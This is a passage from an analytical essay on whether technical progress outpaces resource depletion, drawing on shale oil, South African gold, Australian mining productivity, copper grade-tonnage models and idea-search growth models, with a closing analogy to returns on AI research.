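Enverus's counts of profitable drilling sites have both fallen and risen. In 2022 it estimated that North America had 125,000 sites that could break even below $40 a barrel. A year later it counted about 75,000, even with the limit raised to $45. In 2026 it estimated that the Permian alone had 55,000 sites below $50, about 10% more than a year earlier, even though companies had drilled some 6,000 wells in the meantime. Enverus attributes the increase to a 5% fall in cost per foot and to the discovery that more of the basin's rock is worth drilling, particularly in deeper layers. One of these, the Barnett-Woodford,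 produced wells in 2025 that outperformed the average for their part of the basin by more than 30%. So cheaper drilling has opened up some good new rock as well as poor rock, as deepwater rigs did in the Gulf of Mexico.

Enverus estimates that the Permian's sites that break even below $50 a barrel will last about 11 years at the current pace of drilling. Rystad Energy's *Permian has enough premium inventory to sustain about 16 years of activity* (2026) uses a limit of $55. Both firms sell their analysis to the industry, and their estimates depend on what they assume about costs. Oil executives surveyed by the Dallas Federal Reserve in March 2026 gave higher average break-even prices, $69 and $63 for the Permian's two main sub-basins. The Bakken is closer to running out of good sites. According to a Novi Labs analysis quoted in The Million Dollar Way's *RBN Energy* (2025), companies have drilled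 about 75% of its best sites, and the roughly 6,100 remaining sites that would pay well at recent prices are enough for six years.

Companies are still finding savings. Diamondback Energy (2026), a large Permian producer, told shareholders in May that 11% of its wells had reached their full depth in less than five days. It had also drilled its fastest and cheapest Barnett well, at under $400 per foot of lateral. The company chose these highlights, and drilling speed does not show how much oil a well will produce. Some of the larger gains companies now hope for would come from the oil that existing methods leave behind. Diamondback is testing chemicals that release more of it, and ExxonMobil has used a lighter material in place of ordinary sand in about a quarter of its wells, according to S&P Global.

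### A price shock as a test

At the end of 2025 American output seemed to be levelling off. A column in BOE Report (2025) suggested that the Permian might never exceed its expected December output of 6.76 million barrels a day, because companies had drilled most of the best land. EIA (2025) forecast a slight fall in national output for 2026, when it expected American crude to average only $51 a barrel. In January EIA (2026) forecast a further fall in 2027, because it expected low prices to reduce drilling by more than productivity could offset.

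War with Iran then disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. American crude, which had averaged $65 a barrel in 2025, averaged $84 over the first eight months of 2026, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). By October, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) had replaced the expected decline with growth:

| Date of EIA forecast | Output in 2026 | Output in 2027 |
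|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 13.5 million barrels a day | – |
| January 2026 | About 13.6 million | 13.3 million |
| October 2026 | 13.9 million | 14.3 million |

The forecast for 2027 rose by a million barrels a day in nine months. The rock and the industry's methods could not have changed that much in that time, so the decline that was forecast in January was mainly an effect of price. Diamondback's decisions fit this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company cut its rigs from 17 to 13 in 2025 as prices weakened, and that in May 2026 it was planning to go back up to 17 or 18.

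For the same reason, the growth of 2026 is poor evidence that technology has outpaced depletion. Output in the first half of the year was 0.3 million barrels a day higher than a year earlier, but about 0.2 million of that came from offshore fields in the Gulf, not shale. The increase was also small for a price rise of nearly 30%. A shortage of good sites could explain this, but so could the delay between drilling and production, or doubts about how long high prices would last.

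Output has not levelled off so far. The EIA expects the Permian to average 6.8 million barrels a day in 2026, above the supposed ceiling. National output reached a weekly record of 14.03 million barrels a day in November, according to Kommersant's *США установили новый рекорд по добыче нефти в сутки* (2026). But growth now seems to depend on high prices, and Bakken output was already flat at 1.2 million barrels a day before the shock. A falling yield per foot, or a shrinking number of sites at a fixed break-even price, would be clearer evidence of depletion. The site counts suggest depletion in the Bakken and, for now, a rough balance in the Permian.

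### The three questions

The cost of producing oil from shale fell so far that rock nobody could once drill at a profit became the country's main source of oil. Costs have not fallen steadily since, and they rose in the early 2020s. Shale also did not make oil as cheap as it had been before the peak. American crude sold for a little over $3 a barrel in 1970, or about $26 in 2025 money. The break-even prices that Permian executives reported in 2026 were more than twice that.

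These gains needed substantial outside help. Government programmes paid for early research, a tax credit supported early production, and customers paid prices high enough to make experiments worthwhile. Part of the later rise in output per well came from using more pipe and sand in each. The growth in 2026 followed another jump in prices.

Progress in shale supplied some of the inputs for further progress. Crews learned from each well how to drill the next one faster, and cheaper drilling made more layers profitable. By 2026 some companies could also pay for their own expansion. Diamondback Energy (2026) reported $3.6 billion in operating cash flow in the second quarter, when oil prices were high, and about $1 billion in capital spending. Yet it left its spending plan for the year unchanged and used much of the surplus to repay debt and buy back shares. A good part of its drilling spending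 went to replacing the falling output of its older wells.

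## South African gold and Australian mining: progress that did not get ahead

South African gold output peaked in 1970, the same year as American oil output, but unlike American oil output, it has never recovered. It fell from about 1,000 tonnes in 1970 to about 90 tonnes in 2025. Eighty years before the peak, a new chemical process had saved the country's main goldfield from a crisis that looked just as final.

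### How cyanide rescued the Witwatersrand

Prospectors found the Witwatersrand goldfield, around what is now Johannesburg, in 1886. Its gold lies in reefs, thin layers of rock that reach the surface near the city and slope down to the south. Near the surface, air and rainwater had broken down the pyrite (an iron sulphide) in the reef and left the gold in loose grains. Mills crushed the ore and passed it over mercury, which picks up loose gold. Deeper down, intact pyrite enclosed much of the gold, so the mercury could not reach it. The ore could be just as rich there, but the mills could no longer recover enough of the gold. One in three residents left Johannesburg in the panic that followed, according to The Heritage Portal's *The Pyrites Panic*.

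A cyanide process solved the problem. The chemist John Stewart MacArthur and two doctors, Robert and William Forrest, had developed it in Glasgow in 1887. Workers put the crushed ore in a weak cyanide solution, which dissolves the gold, and then use zinc shavings to turn the gold back into solid metal. In tests at the Salisbury Mine between June and August 1890, the process recovered 90% of the gold, even from tailings, the waste that mills had already thrown away. The mines were running again by 1892.

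The University of Johannesburg's *Deep Level mines of the Rand* credits the cyanide process with saving Johannesburg from becoming a ghost town. A *Presidential Address* on the history of the process says, more cautiously, that it prevented what would probably have been a long stagnation. The second claim is more convincing, because other chemists had already studied how cyanide dissolves gold, and one of them might have found a workable process later.

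Once mills could treat pyritic ore, it paid to mine the reef at depth. Companies sank vertical shafts south of the original workings to reach it, and over the following decades they added stronger hoists, better ventilation and refrigeration. Investors around the world put £116 million to £134 million into the field between 1886 and 1913, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Witwatersrand Gold & the Creation of South Africa*. South Africa produced 40% of the world's gold by 1915 and, according to LBMA's *Spotlight on the South African Market*, more than 70% at the peak in the early 1970s.

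### Half a century of decline

South Africa's share of world gold output is now about 3%. Output figures from BusinessTech's *The industry South Africa was built on is in steep decline*, Central Banking's *South African gold output falls sharply* and USGS's *South Africa*, together with job counts from The Outlier and USGS, allow a rough calculation of output per worker:

| Year | Gold output | Jobs in gold mining | Gold per worker |
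|---|---|---|---|
| About 1988 | 620 tonnes | 536,000 | 1.2 kg |
| 2000 | 428 tonnes | 217,000 | 2.0 kg |
| 2023 | 97 tonnes | 94,000 | 1.0 kg |
| 2024 | 90 tonnes | 90,000 | 1.0 kg |

Output per worker in South African gold mines rose by about 70% between 1988 and 2000, as the mines cut three-fifths of their jobs, but then fell by almost half. Closing the worst shafts probably accounts for part of the rise.

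The ore was also getting poorer. In 2001 the average grade fell by 8.4% to 4.13 grams per tonne, so the mines had to bring up and treat 242 tonnes of rock for each kilogram of gold. Output fell by 8.1% that year. Because the two declines were so close, the mines must have treated about as much rock as the year before but recovered less gold from it.

Mining Weekly's *CoM advances research to address productivity losses in platinum and gold sectors* (2017) quotes a Chamber of Mines speaker as saying that productivity in gold and platinum mining fell by 49% between 1999 and 2014 while labour costs rose by about 309%. If he meant the cost per worker, the labour cost per gram rose about eightfold, while overall prices in South Africa somewhat more than doubled.

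### Geology or circumstances?

Some mines are now up to 4 kilometres deep, and depth raises costs in several ways. The rock gets hotter, so mines have to cool the air before anyone can work in it. At 4 kilometres, the weight of the rock above creates about a thousand times atmospheric pressure, which can make tunnel walls burst without warning, so miners need more supports and must leave some ore in place. Crews also have to travel further to reach the ore face. If travel takes three hours of an eight-hour shift instead of two, working time falls from six hours to five, and output per shift falls by 17% even if everyone works as well as before.

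A low gold price cannot explain the long decline in output. *Gold* (Sheaffer, 2026) estimates that an ounce cost about $35 in 1970, or roughly $290 in 2025 money, and averaged $3,300 in 2025. Output fell by about 90% while the real price rose roughly elevenfold. Bizcommunity's *Metallic minerals emerge as heroes in South African mining production* reports that in 2025 the value of gold sales rose by 29.7% but output fell by 1.7%, a drop the industry's Minerals Council attributed mainly to geology. Statistics South Africa reports that output rose by 8.2% in the first quarter of 2026, but one quarter is too short to show a recovery.

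National politics and power cuts are also weak explanations on their own, because they affected every mine in the country. Daily Investor's *Gold mining has lost its shine in South Africa* reports that gold output has fallen by as much as 85.5% since 1994, while the output of all other mining has risen by 65%. Exploration spending across all minerals fell by 87% between 2006 and 2024, but gold output had already fallen by about 60% by 2001.

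This comparison does not rule out a large effect from wages and electricity, since deep gold mines need more labour and electricity per gram. S&P Global reported that Eskom, which supplies more than 90% of the country's electricity, has at times cut power nationwide. Deep mines cannot do without cooling and hoists, so these cuts harm gold mining more than iron ore mining.

South Africa's gold mines relied for more than a century on low-paid migrant workers, a system that outlasted apartheid, according to the South China Morning Post. Fedderke and Pirouz, who studied the years from 1970 to 1997, found that in the 1990s a growing share of the value of gold and uranium output went to workers and a shrinking share to owners. Part of the rise in costs therefore came from paying workers more fairly, and would have happened even if the rock had not changed. Strikes have also lowered productivity,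 as Neingo and Tholana (2016) point out in *Trends in Productivity in the South African Gold Mining Industry*. Productivity fell in platinum mining too, which suggests that the state of the gold reefs was not the only cause of the decline.

On this evidence, geology was the main cause of the decline, and wages, strikes and power cuts sped it up. Plenty of gold remains. BusinessTech cites an estimate of 68 million ounces of reserves, enough for 27 years of production, and Sheaffer's figure of 5,000 tonnes is more than twice as large. The depth at which mining stops being profitable also depends on the ore. Mponeng, one of the world's deepest mines, produced more gold in the year to June 2024 than any other South African mine owned by Harmony Gold.

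### Why no later invention repeated the rescue

Cyanide solved a single chemical problem, and it worked on pyritic ore at any depth. But heat, pressure and distance get worse with every level. A refrigeration plant makes a deeper level workable, but the mine has to run it for as long as people work there, and the next level needs more cooling. Deep-level engineering kept the field going for decades because it made it possible, though not cheap, to mine very deep ore.

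Cyanide's success also left later chemists less to improve. If a process already recovers 90% of the gold, a perfect one would get only one-ninth more from the same ore. Cyanide had also paid off quickly because the mines, the mills and heaps of treatable waste already existed. A new deep section, by contrast, takes years to develop. Harmony's finance director, quoted in *South Africa's gold producers stay in the shallows as prices surge* (Banya, 2026), said that mining there might not start for two or three years, and asked who knew what the gold price would be by then.

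South African companies are therefore using new technology mostly on easier material. Qala Shallows, the country's first new underground mine in 15 years, opened in October 2025. It is shallow and mechanised, and its planned initial output is 70,000 ounces (about 2 tonnes) a year. Harmony hopes to recover as much as 5.7 million ounces (177 tonnes) from old waste, which equals about two years of national output at the present rate, or about two months at the 1970 rate.

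Other countries gained more from the later inventions. Heap leaching, which for gold uses cyanide instead of acid, lets miners use cheap open pits to extract gold from rock that would not be worth milling. Such methods suit large, shallow deposits far better than a thin reef 4 kilometres down. Sheaffer estimates that Australia mined 280 tonnes of gold in 2025, three times as much as South Africa. Yet productivity in Australian mining as a whole barely grew for three decades, despite better technology and far fewer very deep mines.

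### Correcting Australia's figures

In *Productivity in the Mining Industry*, a study for the Australian government's Productivity Commission, Topp, Soames and colleagues (2008) found that multifactor productivity (the Australian term for total factor productivity) in Australian mining grew by 0.01% a year from 1974–75 to 2006–07. The standard calculation counts workers and machines as inputs, but not the quality of the deposit. When the ore gets worse, a mine needs more labour and machinery per tonne of metal, so measured productivity falls.

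To correct for this, they built an index of "yield". It tracks ore grade for most metals, the share of mined material that companies could sell for coal, and changes in the flow from each field for oil and gas. They then calculated how much the industry would have produced with the same workers, machines and supplies if yields had stayed constant.

Measured productivity falls by more than the yield does, because output here means value added, which is sales minus the cost of purchased supplies. Suppose a mine sells $100 million of metal and spends $40 million on fuel, explosives and other supplies, leaving value added of $60 million. If the ore grade falls by 5% while the price and everything else stay the same, sales drop to $95 million and value added to $55 million. Measured productivity falls by 8.3%, even though people are working as well as before.

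The second correction deals with timing. The standard calculation counts a new mine as a capital input while companies are still building it, but a project takes about three years on average to approach normal output. Productivity therefore seems to fall during an investment boom and to rise when the new mines reach full production. Topp and colleagues adjusted for this delay, with these results:

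| Measure, 1974–75 to 2006–07 | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Mining, standard calculation | 0.01% |
| Mining, corrected for depletion | 2.5% |
| Mining, corrected for depletion and investment delays | 2.3% |
| Manufacturing | 1.3% |
| Whole market sector | 1.1% |

At 2.3% a year, productivity doubles in about 30 years, so the mines of 2006 could have produced roughly twice as much per unit of labour and capital as those of 1974 if the deposits had been equally good. Topp and colleagues credit larger and more automated equipment, a shift from underground to open-pit mining, heap leaching, horizontal drilling and changes in working practices. At the Robe River iron mine, for instance, output per worker rose sharply after managers ended restrictive work rules in 1986. Some new methods failed, including an expensive process for extracting nickel from difficult ores with acid under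 high pressure.

### How good is the correction?

Topp and colleagues left out several kinds of depletion for lack of data, including deeper pits, more remote sites and finer-grained ore, which takes more energy to grind. They made no correction for iron ore because they had no reliable record of the quality of ore in the ground. These conditions probably got worse, in which case both depletion and technical progress were greater than they estimated.

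Other problems would make the estimate too high. As in copper, grades fell partly because new technology let mines choose to work lower-grade ore. The calculation also assumes that mines would have used the same inputs if yields had not fallen. Topp and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates the effect of depletion if falling yields led mines to cut their inputs.

The treatment of oil and gas is the most doubtful part. A field's flow falls as its natural pressure drops, even if equally good fields are available to replace it. The yield index includes that fall but excludes the output a new field adds when it opens. It can therefore show depletion when companies are just replacing old fields with new ones of the same quality. Managi and colleagues avoided this problem in the Gulf of Mexico by comparing fields only at the same age. Oil and gas made up 31% of Australian mining's value added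 in 2006–07, so the error could be substantial.

Syed, Grafton and colleagues (2015), in *Multifactor productivity growth and the Australian mining sector*, measured depletion by energy consumption instead of yields. After correcting for depletion, they also found productivity growth of 2.5% a year from 1985–86 to 2009–10, compared with a fall of 0.65% a year before correction. This agreement is reassuring, though the two studies share an author, Dean Parham. However, when Syed and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the sources of growth, they found no significant effect of technological change between 1990–91 and 2009–10. The significant gains came from larger scale and from technical efficiency, which means getting closer to the best results possible with existing methods. Mines therefore improved greatly after correction for depletion, but perhaps more through bigger operations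 and better management than through invention. Gains of this kind could run out sooner, since a mine that already follows best practice cannot improve further by catching up with others.

### No progress and cancelled progress

Productivity can stay flat because nobody has improved anything, or because depletion has cancelled large improvements. Cutting research makes costs rise only in the second case, as it did in the hypothetical mine whose funders lost interest. Topp and colleagues' results suggest that depletion cancelled large improvements in Australian mining, even if their estimate is a percentage point too high.

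But the two cases lead to the same result for an industry that must fund its next improvements from its own gains. Progress that only offsets depletion keeps the mines open but leaves no extra output per worker or machine to invest.

Improvement in Australian mining did not keep up with depletion in the early 2000s. Measured productivity fell by 24.3% between 2000–01 and 2006–07. Topp and colleagues estimate that depletion lowered productivity by 24.2 percentage points and investment delays lowered it by 8.1, while all other factors together raised it by 8.0. That increase is about 1.3% a year, well below the long-run rate of 2.3%, so underlying progress seems to have slowed just as depletion sped up.

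By the time prices began to surge in 2003–04, depletion had taken 16.8 points off Australian mining productivity. That loss came before high prices could draw companies to poorer deposits, which was Tilton's explanation for the fall in copper productivity in the same decade. Falling oil output was a major reason for the loss. Production at the largest fields had been declining for years, and fields in the newer Bonaparte basin, off the north coast, emptied faster than expected. Because of the problem with the oil index, some of the 16.8 points may reflect the normal ageing of fields rather than poorer remaining deposits.

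Topp and colleagues expected productivity to recover once the new mines reached full output. The recovery took longer than they expected because investment kept growing. According to the employers' group AREEA, productivity fell until 2013–14, then rose for the next two years as spending on new projects declined. That pattern supports their account of investment delays. The recovery did not last. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Industry Multifactor Productivity* (2026) reports that productivity fell by 3.3% in 2024–25, the fifth yearly fall in a row. Output dropped by 1.1% while hours worked rose by 5.6%, which the bureau blames on bad weather and maintenance. Weather should roughly average out over several years, so it is unlikely to explain all five falls. The official figures are not corrected for depletion, so we can't tell from them whether technique stopped improving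 or depletion again outweighed the improvement.

### The three questions

Cyanide almost certainly lowered the cost of Witwatersrand gold in the 1890s, because it let mills recover 90% of the gold from ore that had been close to worthless. In recent decades the cost has risen so much that output has fallen despite an elevenfold increase in the real price since 1970. Australian mining needed about as much labour and capital per unit of output in 2006–07 as in 1974–75, and the amount has probably risen since.

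Both industries depended on outside inputs. The Witwatersrand mines relied on chemistry from Glasgow, foreign capital and migrant workers on very low wages. Australian coal companies adapted underground machinery from the United States, and mining companies bought computers and surveying technology that other industries had helped to develop. Australia's corrected growth of 2.3% a year, like Parry's estimates for copper, does not show how much research the gain required.

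Each round of progress provided only part of what the next one needed. Cyanide made it possible to recover gold from old waste, and companies still rely partly on such dumps, but reprocessing a dump uses it up. Successful mines also gave investors a reason to pay for deeper shafts, but each shaft led to ore that was harder to reach. In Australia, depletion cancelled nearly all the gain in productivity, so better technique left little to reinvest. Customers paid for the investment boom of the 2000s through record prices, while measured productivity was falling.

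## How much more lies in poorer deposits, and in harder ideas

Depletion cancelled nearly all the progress in Australian mining, while in the Permian Basin cheaper drilling has so far opened enough new rock to replace the sites that companies used up. Part of the difference is geological. When better techniques make a slightly poorer grade of rock worth mining, the amount of metal this adds can be large or small. Each further step down in grade usually takes more research, but the research needed per tonne rises only if research grows faster than the amount of metal each step adds.

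Suppose the first step takes one unit of research and makes one unit of metal available to mine, and each later step takes twice as much research as the one before. The sixth step then takes 32 units of research.

| Metal opened by each step, relative to the one before | Metal opened five steps later | Research per unit of metal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 32 | 1 |
| 3 times | 243 | 0.13 |

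In the middle row, research has become 32 times harder per step, but a tonne still takes the same amount of research. Anyone who looked only at the difficulty of the steps would expect a tonne to take more research over time in all three rows. The dividing line is an r of 1, as it is for software. The middle row is on that line because doubling cumulative research doubles the metal opened, while the other two rows correspond to an r of about 0.6 and 1.6. But copper can't do research, so an r above 1 reduces the research needed per tonne without making research go faster.

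### Lasky's relation

The best-known formula for how much more metal lies at lower grades comes from Samuel Lasky, a geologist at the US Geological Survey. De la Torre Palacios and Espi (2019), in *Significance of the "cut off-average*, explain that he meant it to help engineers estimate the recoverable reserves of a single deposit, and that at first it applied only to copper porphyries. A mining company chooses a cut-off grade, the poorest rock it will treat as ore. Lowering the cut-off adds rock but reduces the average grade of the total. Lasky's relation, published in 1950, is

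average grade = a − b × ln(tonnage)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants. Each equal drop in the average grade multiplies the tonnage of ore by the same factor.

The tonnage of metal grows more slowly. Suppose a deposit has 100 million tonnes of ore with an average grade of 1%, or 200 million tonnes if the company accepts an average of 0.8%. The formula then gives:

| Ore | Average grade | Copper in the ore |
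|---|---|---|
| 100 million tonnes | 1.0% | 1.0 million tonnes |
| 200 million | 0.8% | 1.6 million |
| 400 million | 0.6% | 2.4 million |
| 800 million | 0.4% | 3.2 million |
| 1,600 million | 0.2% | 3.2 million |

The last doubling adds 800 million tonnes of rock and no copper. One more would bring the average grade to zero, which is impossible because the earlier rock contains copper. In *The Lasky cumulative tonnage-grade relationship*, DeYoung (1981) warns that the formula gives physically impossible results below some grade, and that later writers have sometimes misinterpreted Lasky's work.

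The relation between grade and tonnage is also less certain across deposits than within one. *Grade and Tonnage Relationships Among Copper Deposits* (1975) compares 267 deposits of three types and concludes that, within a type, large tonnage and high grade probably have different geological causes. An explorer who accepts a lower grade therefore can't count on finding a larger deposit.

Wellmer and colleagues applied Lasky's relation to all the copper mined worldwide since 1900. On their fitted line, the average grade falls by about 0.24 percentage points each time cumulative output doubles. They extended the line to a cut-off of 0.06%, the lowest any mine now uses, and estimated that 6.7 billion tonnes of copper remain, enough for about 325 years at the present rate. The estimates they cite from other methods range from 5.6 to 6.4 billion tonnes, though some of these include past output.

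The line may be too optimistic, because it implies that newly mined copper should now come from ore with a grade of about 0.9%, while the world average in 2018 was 0.56%. Wellmer and colleagues attribute the steep recent fall in grade to high prices, which made poorer ore profitable. If they are right, the gap is weak evidence about the geology.

They also show that a good fit can mislead. Since 1959, the average grade of all copper mined to date has fallen in almost a straight line as cumulative output has grown. That line fits even better than Lasky's curve, but it implies that only 0.33 billion tonnes remain, less than 16 years' supply. Mining companies had already identified more than twice that much in reserves.

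### A growth model with geology in it

Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2015), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, built a model of the whole economy in which mining companies pay for research that lets them work poorer ore. It starts with a simple description of the earth's crust:

R(O) = δ/O

Here O is the ore grade, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and R is the quantity of metal at that grade. The constant δ is larger for metals that are more common in the crust. Adding up all the metal from pure nuggets down to the lowest workable grade, O\*, gives

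S = −δ × ln(O\*)

which is positive because the logarithm of a fraction is negative. A second equation describes technology:

O\* = e^(−μN)

N is the level of extraction technology, and μ measures how far an advance lowers the workable grade. Each advance lowers it by less than the one before. Substituting this into the formula for S cancels the logarithm against the exponential, leaving

S = δμN

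so every advance opens the same amount of metal. Lowering the workable grade from 2% to 1%, for example, takes 1.7 times as much research as lowering it from 3% to 2%, but it also opens 1.7 times as much metal. This is the middle row of the step example.

Technology advances at the rate dN/dt = ηM, where M is research spending and η is the productivity of research. Competition then brings the price of the metal to

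price = (1/η + ψ) / (δμ)

where ψ is the cost of building the equipment for one new grade. Nothing on the right-hand side changes as miners use up the better ore, so the price stays level.

Even at a level price, research spending must double for output to double, because output in the model equals δμηM. Sales revenue also doubles, which pays for the extra research but leaves no surplus to make research grow faster than output. Each technology also works at only one grade and becomes useless once miners have used up the ore of that grade. In the model's other industries, an invention remains useful and adds to later ones. Schwerhoff and Stuermer therefore conclude that extraction has constant returns and is "not an engine of growth".

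The exact cancellation follows from the two curves they chose, which they call a first approximation. If the quantity of metal grows faster than the difficulty of the research, the price falls and the economy grows faster. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. Their evidence that research gets harder is that copper grades have fallen more and more slowly over two centuries, even though research spending, for which they have no figures, has presumably not shrunk.

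Lasky's relation offers a rough check. In the model, every halving of the grade takes the same research and opens the same amount of metal. On the line that Wellmer and colleagues fitted, the amounts vary:

| Fall in the grade of newly mined ore | Copper opened |
|---|---|
| 1.6% to 0.8% | 0.8 billion tonnes |
| 0.8% to 0.4% | 2.0 billion |
| 0.4% to 0.2% | 2.3 billion |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 1.7 billion |

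So until recently, each halving of ore grade would have increased the available copper by more than the model assumes. The next two halvings would increase it by roughly as much as the model assumes, and later ones by less. Most of this is extrapolated from a line that already doesn't fit today's grades, so at best it suggests that the model's assumption is reasonable for copper over the range of grades that miners are likely to work next.

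### Three centuries of output and prices

Schwerhoff and Stuermer support the model with data on 65 metals, fuels and other minerals from 1700 to 2018. Total extraction rose more than 6,000-fold, from 3.3 million tonnes to 21 billion, while the world economy grew about 190-fold. Extraction per person rose from about 5 kilograms a year to 3,000. The data cover only eight resources in 1700, so much of the increase comes from materials that people hardly used then, such as oil and natural gas.

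Over the same period, an average of the inflation-adjusted prices shows no lasting rise. For most individual resources, the yearly price change did not differ significantly from zero. Oil and gas have become more expensive since the 1970s, which Schwerhoff and Stuermer attribute to changes in who controlled the market rather than to geology.

Prices this volatile could easily hide a rise of 0.3% a year, which would multiply the price by 2.6 over 318 years. The inflation index is also a problem, as it was for copper's price trend, and the average gives a minor mineral such as vermiculite as much weight as oil. Even a truly level price would not show that geology had offset harder research, because cheap fuel and bigger trucks could also have kept prices level. Still, the data are strong evidence against the older theory that depletion must make minerals steadily more expensive.

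### The mineralogical barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner argued that the supply of workable metal does not keep growing smoothly as grades fall. In copper ore, the copper forms minerals of its own, mostly sulphides, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms take the place of other atoms inside common minerals such as biotite, a dark mica. Grinding and flotation can't separate them, so a company would have to break down the mica chemically. Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, estimated what that would do to energy use:

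| Source of the copper | Grade | Coal needed per kilogram of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphide ore | 0.7% | 4.1 kg |
| Sulphide ore | 0.1% | 19.3 kg |
| Rock with copper in its mica | 0.1% | 188 kg |

Skinner called this jump the mineralogical barrier. He put the lower limit for sulphide ores at about 0.1% copper. He thought large bodies of ordinary rock would contain less than that, so the real jump would be more than tenfold. He expected the same problem for every metal that makes up less than 0.01% of the crust, including lead, tin and silver. Iron and aluminium avoid it because they are common enough to form their own minerals in ordinary rock.

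The tenfold figure is an extrapolation. Nobody was producing copper from mica, so Skinner started from an estimate of the energy needed to extract aluminium from clay. The clay was 15.9% aluminium and his mica concentrate would be 0.3% copper, so he multiplied the energy by 53. He considered the result optimistic because it assumed maximum efficiency at every stage, but it also assumed that nobody would find a method better suited to such dilute metal.

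Geologists have not settled whether the barrier exists. Schwerhoff and Stuermer cite Gerst, who studied copper deposits and could neither confirm nor refute it. According to Wellmer and colleagues, the Aitik mine in Sweden uses a cut-off of 0.06% copper, which is below Skinner's limit. This is limited evidence against the barrier, because about 40% of the mine's revenue comes from gold and silver, and its average ore contains 0.22% copper. Even if the distribution of copper has two separate peaks, one for ore and one for ordinary rock, this might not hurt miners soon. In simulations from *Modelling the Skinner Thesis*, copper grades fell more slowly with two peaks than with one.

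Even if the barrier exists, it may be far away. Skinner estimated that between 0.001% and 0.01% of a scarce metal in the crust is in ore minerals. With Schwerhoff and Stuermer's figure for copper in the crust, that works out to between 15 and 150 billion tonnes, or roughly 650 to 6,500 years of output at the 2025 rate. Much of that copper is probably too deep to mine, and if output rose by 2% a year, 15 billion tonnes would last only about 130 years and 150 billion about 250.

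The growth model also allows for a jump in cost. Schwerhoff and Stuermer note that an unexpected break in the geology would move the economy from one steady path to another. The price of copper would rise, but it could then stay level again.

### The energy objection

In *The mineral question* (2013), the chemist Ugo Bardi points out that digging, hauling and grinding take roughly twice as much energy per tonne of metal each time the grade halves, if the technique stays the same. Only smelting and refining are unaffected, because by then the mill has removed most of the waste rock. Meanwhile, the fuels that supply the energy are also becoming harder to extract. Without relying on a barrier, he concludes that technology can reduce the effects of depletion but cannot replace energy.

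Bardi accepts that better equipment can save 20% to 30% of a mine's energy, and more than 50% in some operations such as milling, but these savings have diminishing returns. A mill that halves its energy use per tonne of rock offsets one halving of the ore grade, and must halve it again to offset the next.

This objection exposes a gap in the growth model. In the model, once somebody has invented the equipment for a given grade, extracting a tonne of metal costs the same as at any other grade. Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that they left out energy. If energy is a large part of the cost, the price can rise even while the research cost per tonne stays level.

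The history of copper supports both sides. Improvements in technology offset the fall in ore grade over eighty years as a whole, but they have not kept up with it since the 1970s. Bardi also argued that fuel would grow scarce, but the shale boom makes that part of his argument look weaker.

Substitution also limits how expensive copper could become. Bardi estimates that an aluminium wire takes about twice as much energy to make as a copper wire with the same electrical properties. If producing copper took ten times as much energy as it does now, many users would switch to aluminium long before miners started extracting copper from ordinary rock.

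### Ideas as random draws

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum models research in a way that closely resembles the search for ore. Each attempt is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. Most draws are worse than what people already use, and only the best one so far matters. After K attempts, the best technique found is typically about as good as the level that only one draw in K would exceed.

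How fast the best technique improves depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly techniques become rarer as they get better. In a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the share of techniques better than x is x^(−θ), and the best of K draws is roughly K^(1/θ). In a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the share is e^(−x), and the best of K draws is roughly ln K.

| Attempts so far | Best technique, heavy tail (θ = 2) | Best technique, thin tail |
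|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 31,600 | 20.7 |

With the heavy tail, every thousandfold increase in attempts makes the best technique about 32 times better. With the thin tail, the same increase adds 6.9, which is a smaller percentage gain each time. If no technique can exceed some maximum, progress slows as it nears that maximum. Kortum showed that a Pareto distribution produces steady percentage growth in productivity when cumulative research grows at a steady percentage rate.

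The chance that the next attempt beats all the earlier ones is 1/K, whatever the shape of the tail, so breakthroughs become rarer unless the number of attempts per year keeps growing. Kortum used this to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply. Progress need not slow, however, because with a heavy tail each breakthrough tends to be a bigger improvement than the last, just as moving to poorer ore that is harder to mine can make more metal available.

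For a heavy tail, the returns to research, r, equal 1/θ, so r exceeds 1 only if θ is below 1. A Pareto distribution with θ below 1 has no finite average, because a few extraordinary techniques outweigh all the rest. That is a strong assumption about a fixed pool of ideas, though it matters less if research also changes the pool.

### Combining ideas

Charles Jones, whose growth model supplies the formula for r, later showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that progress can continue at a steady rate even with a thin tail. He treats new ideas as combinations of existing ones, as a recipe combines ingredients. If each ingredient can be included or left out, 20 ingredients make about a million possible recipes, 21 make about two million and 40 make about a trillion.

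N ingredients can be combined into 2^N possible recipes. If the quality of each recipe is a draw from a thin-tailed distribution, the best is roughly ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N. The quality of the best recipe is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, and if one grows by 2% a year, so does the other. The number of possible recipes grows fast enough to make up for the rarity of good ones. Shale oil, which came from combining two old techniques, is a simple example from the resource industries.

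This result depends on two demanding conditions. The number of known ingredients must keep growing at a steady percentage rate, which in Jones's model takes a growing number of researchers. The number of recipes that people evaluate must also grow as fast as the number of possible recipes. A laboratory that has 40 ingredients but can test only a million recipes will try about one in a million of the possible ones. If it can't test more as it adds ingredients, and has no good way to guess which recipes will work, it is again drawing from a thin tail.

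### What nobody can sample

Geologists can test their assumptions about the crust by drilling into unmined rock, measuring its grade and comparing hundreds of deposits. AI researchers know how useful the improvements found so far have been, which is like knowing the grades of the ore already mined. They don't know whether the distribution of the remaining ideas has a heavy tail, a thin tail or something like Skinner's barrier, or how many useful combinations remain.

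Two curves that closely fit the historical data for copper gave estimates of 0.33 billion and 6.7 billion tonnes for the amount remaining. Geologists could reject the smaller estimate because companies had already measured more copper than that in the ground. AI forecasters have no comparable stock of measured but unused ideas to check an extrapolation against.

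## What the resource cases show side by side

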